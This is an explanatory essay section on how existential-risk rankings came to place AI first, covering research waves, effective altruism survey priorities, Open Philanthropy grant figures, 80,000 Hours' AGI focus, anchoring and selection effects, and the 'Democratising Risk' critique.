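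Climate change ranks high on general lists of threats, and a finance minister has good reason to put it there, because it is already causing harm. Climate Action Tracker reports more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026. If that many people died every year until 2100, the total would be about 3.7 million, less than 0.05% of the world's present population. Deaths on that scale give someone estimating the chance of extinction almost no reason to rank climate change high.

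Many non-experts see climate change as a threat to humanity's survival. 80,000 Hours cites a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed" when asked about climate change. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called climate change an "existential threat". In ordinary speech, that phrase can describe a danger to a low-lying island state or to a way of life, which would not be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

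Lists of priorities differ again, because they also depend on how much other people are already doing. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends more than $640 billion a year on climate change and about $1 billion on preventing catastrophic pandemics. Halstead would like governments and companies to spend more on the climate, but he thinks one more donor or researcher would usually do more good by focusing on engineered viruses, AI or nuclear war, because so few people work on them.

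## The people and funders behind the rankings

Advice like Halstead's steers money and careers towards risks that already rank high and that few people work on. If the people who follow it then write the next ranking, the order may persist whether or not the dangers have changed. Some people in the field have raised this worry, and parts of it can be checked against surveys, grant figures and dates.

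### Three waves of research

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the study of existential risk into three overlapping waves. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its central ideas were transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, and total utilitarianism, which holds that a world is better the more well-being it contains, so adding happy people improves it. For someone who accepts both, a future with vast numbers of enhanced people is enormously valuable, and the technologies that could bring it about are also the ones most likely to prevent it. Researchers in this wave concentrated on a few such technologies, including nanotechnology, AI and genetic engineering.

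The second wave grew with effective altruism after 2009. Effective altruists compare problems by how important they are, how neglected they are, and how much progress extra work would bring. By those standards, many of them favoured AI and engineered pandemics. Beard and Torres point out that nuclear war and climate change already had far more people working on them, so this preference didn't necessarily mean they thought AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

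In the third wave, which Beard and Torres date to about 2014, researchers joined from fields such as disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They study how a shock spreads through societies that are already fragile, and they pay more attention to climate change and ecological collapse. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher in public policy, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, involve clever technology and fit neatly into one discipline. She wanted more work on "unsexy" risks, such as soil erosion and overfishing, which build up slowly.

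Beard and Torres are critics as well as historians. Beard led the 2020 review of estimation methods, and Torres is a prominent opponent of longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. They place Torres's own work in the third wave and say that the first two rested on values that few people share. They also stress that the waves aren't rival camps and that many researchers have moved between them. In *Afterword* (2023), Beard acknowledges that other scholars tell the field's history differently.

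This history fits the fall of nanotechnology well, because the transhumanists cared about nanotechnology and the effective altruists mostly didn't take it up. It fits the rise of AI less well, since both groups cared about AI. Climate change has not risen in the rankings with the third wave, perhaps partly because systems researchers, who object to giving each risk a separate number, seldom publish rankings. The published rankings therefore largely leave out the people most inclined to rate climate change highly.

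### What effective altruists have given priority to

Surveys of effective altruists have asked since 2015 how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. In 2015 global health and poverty clearly led. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* put AI third, behind global poverty and research into which causes deserve priority, with climate change fourth and biosecurity fifth. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss reported that AI had drawn level with global health and poverty at the top. Of roughly 1,850 respondents, 35% called AI a top priority, 30% global health and poverty, and 15% biosecurity. Climate change received its lowest average rating so far.

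AI was therefore still catching up with poverty as a priority within the movement after it had taken first place in the risk rankings. Priorities and risk rankings aren't directly comparable, because someone can think AI is the greatest threat to humanity and still want to spend more on malaria. But members' views probably came slowly to resemble those of the people who wrote the risk rankings. The surveys don't suggest that ordinary members pushed AI up those rankings.

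By contrast, nuclear security's rating rose from 2018 to 2020 and then fell until 2024, despite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Pedersen and Moss suggest that the war may have contributed to the 2020 peak, but the peak came two years before the full-scale invasion. In Ord's view, the danger had grown and the field had lost its main funder, both of which effective altruists would normally count as reasons to give a problem more attention.

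Pedersen and Moss found that involvement in the movement was the best predictor of people's priorities. Highly engaged respondents wanted to give 38.9% of resources to long-term causes, which included global catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to helping people alive today. Less engaged respondents chose 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Either involvement changes people's minds or people who disagree drift away, and a single survey can't show which.

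Respondents' philosophical views helped predict how they rated AI, but hardly predicted how they rated nuclear security or biosecurity. Respondents rated AI higher if they thought the far future was the most important consideration, were comfortable backing projects with a small chance of a huge effect, or were less willing to defer to mainstream experts. Someone's support for work on AI may therefore reflect their ethics and their attitude to long shots as much as the probability they would assign to the risk.

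### Grants for AI and biosecurity

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the field's largest funder. Its chief executive, Berger (2025), writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it began supporting AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. He quotes his co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and expected its effects to be mostly good but possibly catastrophic.

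Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, added up the foundation's grants from its online database on 1 December 2021. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives later figures:

| Period | AI | Biosecurity | AI ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years to 1 December 2021 | $196 million | $99 million | 2.0 |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
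| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far | – |

AI and biosecurity have taken a growing share of Coefficient Giving's money. Funding for each more than doubled in 2025, while the funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by just over half. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

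The rows aren't strictly comparable. The first covers every grant the foundation filed under AI, including some unrelated to existential risk, while the later ones cover technical safety, security and building up the field. Cremer and Kemp also found $37 million in funding for global catastrophic risks in general, but didn't divide it by hazard.

The ratios also don't measure how likely each danger is, since spending can depend on when the money is needed. If AI may arrive within ten years, for example, money for making it safe has to be spent early, while some defences against pandemics will still be useful decades from now.

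### 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute

80,000 Hours had listed AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but it also researched and promoted careers in many other areas. In March 2025, it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) might plausibly arrive by 2030. It accepted that other areas would become more neglected as a result. Early in 2026, it kept the same priorities but changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date.

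One reader of the forum version of the announcement objected that if AI was five years away, specialists in nuclear war and pandemics needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. A staff member agreed that such work was still important, and said that 80,000 Hours would continue to cover it where it affected how the arrival of AI went and had recently updated its material on mirror bacteria.

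The change matters for the rankings because 80,000 Hours published some of the few numerical estimates for climate change and nanotechnology. Those pages are still online, but the organisation now has little reason to revise them. In a few years, a reader may mistake a figure last reviewed in the early 2020s for a current judgment.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The closure broke up the group that had written or co-written nearly every ranking between 2002 and 2020, so future rankings will probably come from a wider range of places.

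### How a small field can bias a ranking

The first people to list the risks influence which questions everyone else answers. Cremer and Kemp counted a combined 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers by May 2021, compared with 24 for a 2018 paper proposing that researchers start from society's weaknesses instead of individual hazards. They call the comparison imperfect, and the 2018 paper was also much newer. Leaving a risk off a questionnaire, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament did with nanotechnology, can matter more than any bias in the answers.

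Later assessors may also anchor on numbers they have seen. Suppose one author publishes an estimate of 10%, and two others would have said 1% and 2% without reading it. If each moves halfway towards 10%, they will say 5.5% and 6%. The median of the three estimates rises from 2% to 6%, and the three experts appear to be in rough agreement.

Some later work relies on earlier estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took one of their ranges for pandemics directly from the 2008 survey, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review from 2025, refers readers to Ord for the comparative likelihood of the risks. But anchoring has not made everyone agree. Ord's estimate for pandemics is almost 300 times the superforecasters' estimate, though they made theirs two years after his book came out. People may find it easier to reject a published number than to question the order of a whole list, but no one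 has tested this for existential risks.

A field can also end up with high estimates because of who joins it. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument about some danger, and 50 of them put the risk at 10% while the other 950 put it at 0.1%. If all 50 go to work on the problem, along with 5% of the rest, the new field has 50 worried members and about 48 unworried ones. Its median estimate is 10%, a hundred times the median of the original audience, although nobody has changed their mind. The 50 might still be right, perhaps because they understood the argument better than the others did.

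This kind of selection should inflate the estimate for any risk that attracts its own specialists. But if it explains why the tournament's specialists gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, it raised the estimates for AI and nuclear war by nearly the same factor and did not change their order.

Funding can also affect rankings more subtly, by making a danger seem more likely. A funder that pays a hundred people to study a danger will get more papers about how it could happen than one that pays two, and readers may find the danger more likely after a dozen detailed scenarios than after one. In a recent example, Berger reports that a group his foundation funds worked with the scientists who published the warning about mirror bacteria. The foundation also spent about $25 million in 2024 on better tests of what AI agents can do, and started a forecasting programme partly to help measure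 catastrophic risks. It therefore funds some of the work on the dangers and some of the attempts to estimate them.

None of this makes the findings wrong. Whether mirror bacteria could evade every immune system does not depend on who paid for the report. Research can also lower an estimate, as the asteroid survey did. But astronomers had an agreed way to measure the remaining danger, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. A researcher whose salary depends on a risk being taken seriously also has less reason to publish arguments that it is small.

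### The critique in *Democratising Risk*

Cremer and Kemp wrote their paper while working at the two best-known centres in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They call the dominant way of thinking the "techno-utopian approach", and define it as a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Kemp later led the work on *Climate Endgame*.

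Their first complaint is that few people hold these values. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. The values affect what counts as a catastrophe. By Bostrom's definition, a billion years of peace and equality would be an existential catastrophe if humanity never developed much further technology. Many people would find it strange to class that future with a nuclear war that kills everyone.

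Cremer and Kemp also object to the usual way of comparing hazards, which is to ask whether each one could kill everybody. They think this rewards speculation, because nobody can rule out the worst case when there is little evidence. Climate scientists, by contrast, have a great deal of data, which limits what they can plausibly claim. A field that looks for one hazard capable of killing everyone, they write, "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much a given process adds to the overall chance of extinction, considering how fragile the world already is.

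They also doubt that anyone can check Ord's estimates, and they fear that putting a number on a hunch makes it look scientific. They add that his estimate for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they consider a doubtful guide to whether AI is an existential risk at all.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from its ethics, to recruit from more disciplines, and to let the public help decide which risks are worth taking. They note that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of its money comes from a few technology billionaires. In the version published in 2024, they argue that the field's approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

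The paper caused a dispute before it appeared. Cremer wrote in her forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) that she and her co-author had lost friends and collaborators over it. Some of the more than twenty people who read drafts told them that no techno-utopian approach existed, or that it didn't dominate the field, which already had a wide range of views. Others accused them of lacking rigour. Several senior researchers privately feared that criticising leading figures would lose them grants, though Cremer didn't know whether they were right to worry. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, replied that he was sorry about their experience and would be glad to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas.

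The argument about openness has continued. One established researcher called the movement unusually welcoming to criticism and asked who else had suffered for criticizing it. The critics answered that few examples would be visible because fear keeps people from publishing. This would be hard to settle from published work. If the critics are right, the literature behind the rankings underrepresents doubts about the top risks.

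The critique has two problems as an explanation of why AI ranks first. Bostrom's broad definition can't be the reason, because the organisers of both the 2008 survey and the 2022 tournament asked about human extinction, and AI came first or joint first in each. Speculation can't be enough to keep a risk at the top either, because nanotechnology fell in the rankings even though it was at least as speculative as AI and mattered just as much to transhumanists.

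Cremer and Kemp have a stronger case on climate change, whose place depends heavily on whether assessors count its indirect effects. Transhumanism may also have influenced estimates through the belief that superintelligence and molecular factories will arrive within a lifetime. Unlike concern for trillions of future people, this belief is a reason to think AI more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone, because it raises the estimated chance that the hazard arises at all.

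### The order of events

Dates rule out some of the simpler stories about money:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom ranks nanotechnology first and AI fourth |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens |
| 2008 | AI and nanotechnology weapons tie for first place in the Oxford survey |
| 2009 | Effective altruism begins to take shape |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy starts to fund AI safety |
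| 2016 | 80,000 Hours makes AI its top problem |
| 2020 | Ord puts AI first on its own |
| 2022 | Both groups in the forecasting tournament put AI first |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours largely stops work on other problems |

AI ranked joint first in 2008, seven years before the field's largest funder gave any money to work on AI risk and before the effective altruism movement existed. Large grants therefore can't explain that ranking.

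Overlap between the respondents and the transhumanist movement might explain the ranking. Bostrom, whose institute organised the conference, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association ten years earlier. The two dangers that tied for first came from the two technologies transhumanists hoped for most, as one would expect if many respondents thought both were on their way. This evidence is only suggestive, because one can't tell from a median how many respondents were transhumanists, and people with no interest in enhancing themselves could also have found the arguments convincing.

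The grants don't seem to have later caused a large rise in estimates of the risks they paid people to study. By 2022, Open Philanthropy had given nearly $300 million for AI and biosecurity, while the main funder of nuclear work was pulling out. Yet specialists' median estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war were all lower than in 2008, by similar proportions. A large effect would probably have made AI and engineered pandemics gain on nuclear war, but the comparison is too rough to rule out a modest one.

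Funders and advisers may have had more influence over the risks that dropped out. One insider guessed that nanotechnology dropped out because effective altruists had adopted their founders' interests, and once few people worked on it, few were left to ask for it to be put back on the questionnaires.

But membership in this community can't fully explain AI's place in the rankings. The tournament's superforecasters also ranked AI first as a cause of extinction, though few of them were members.
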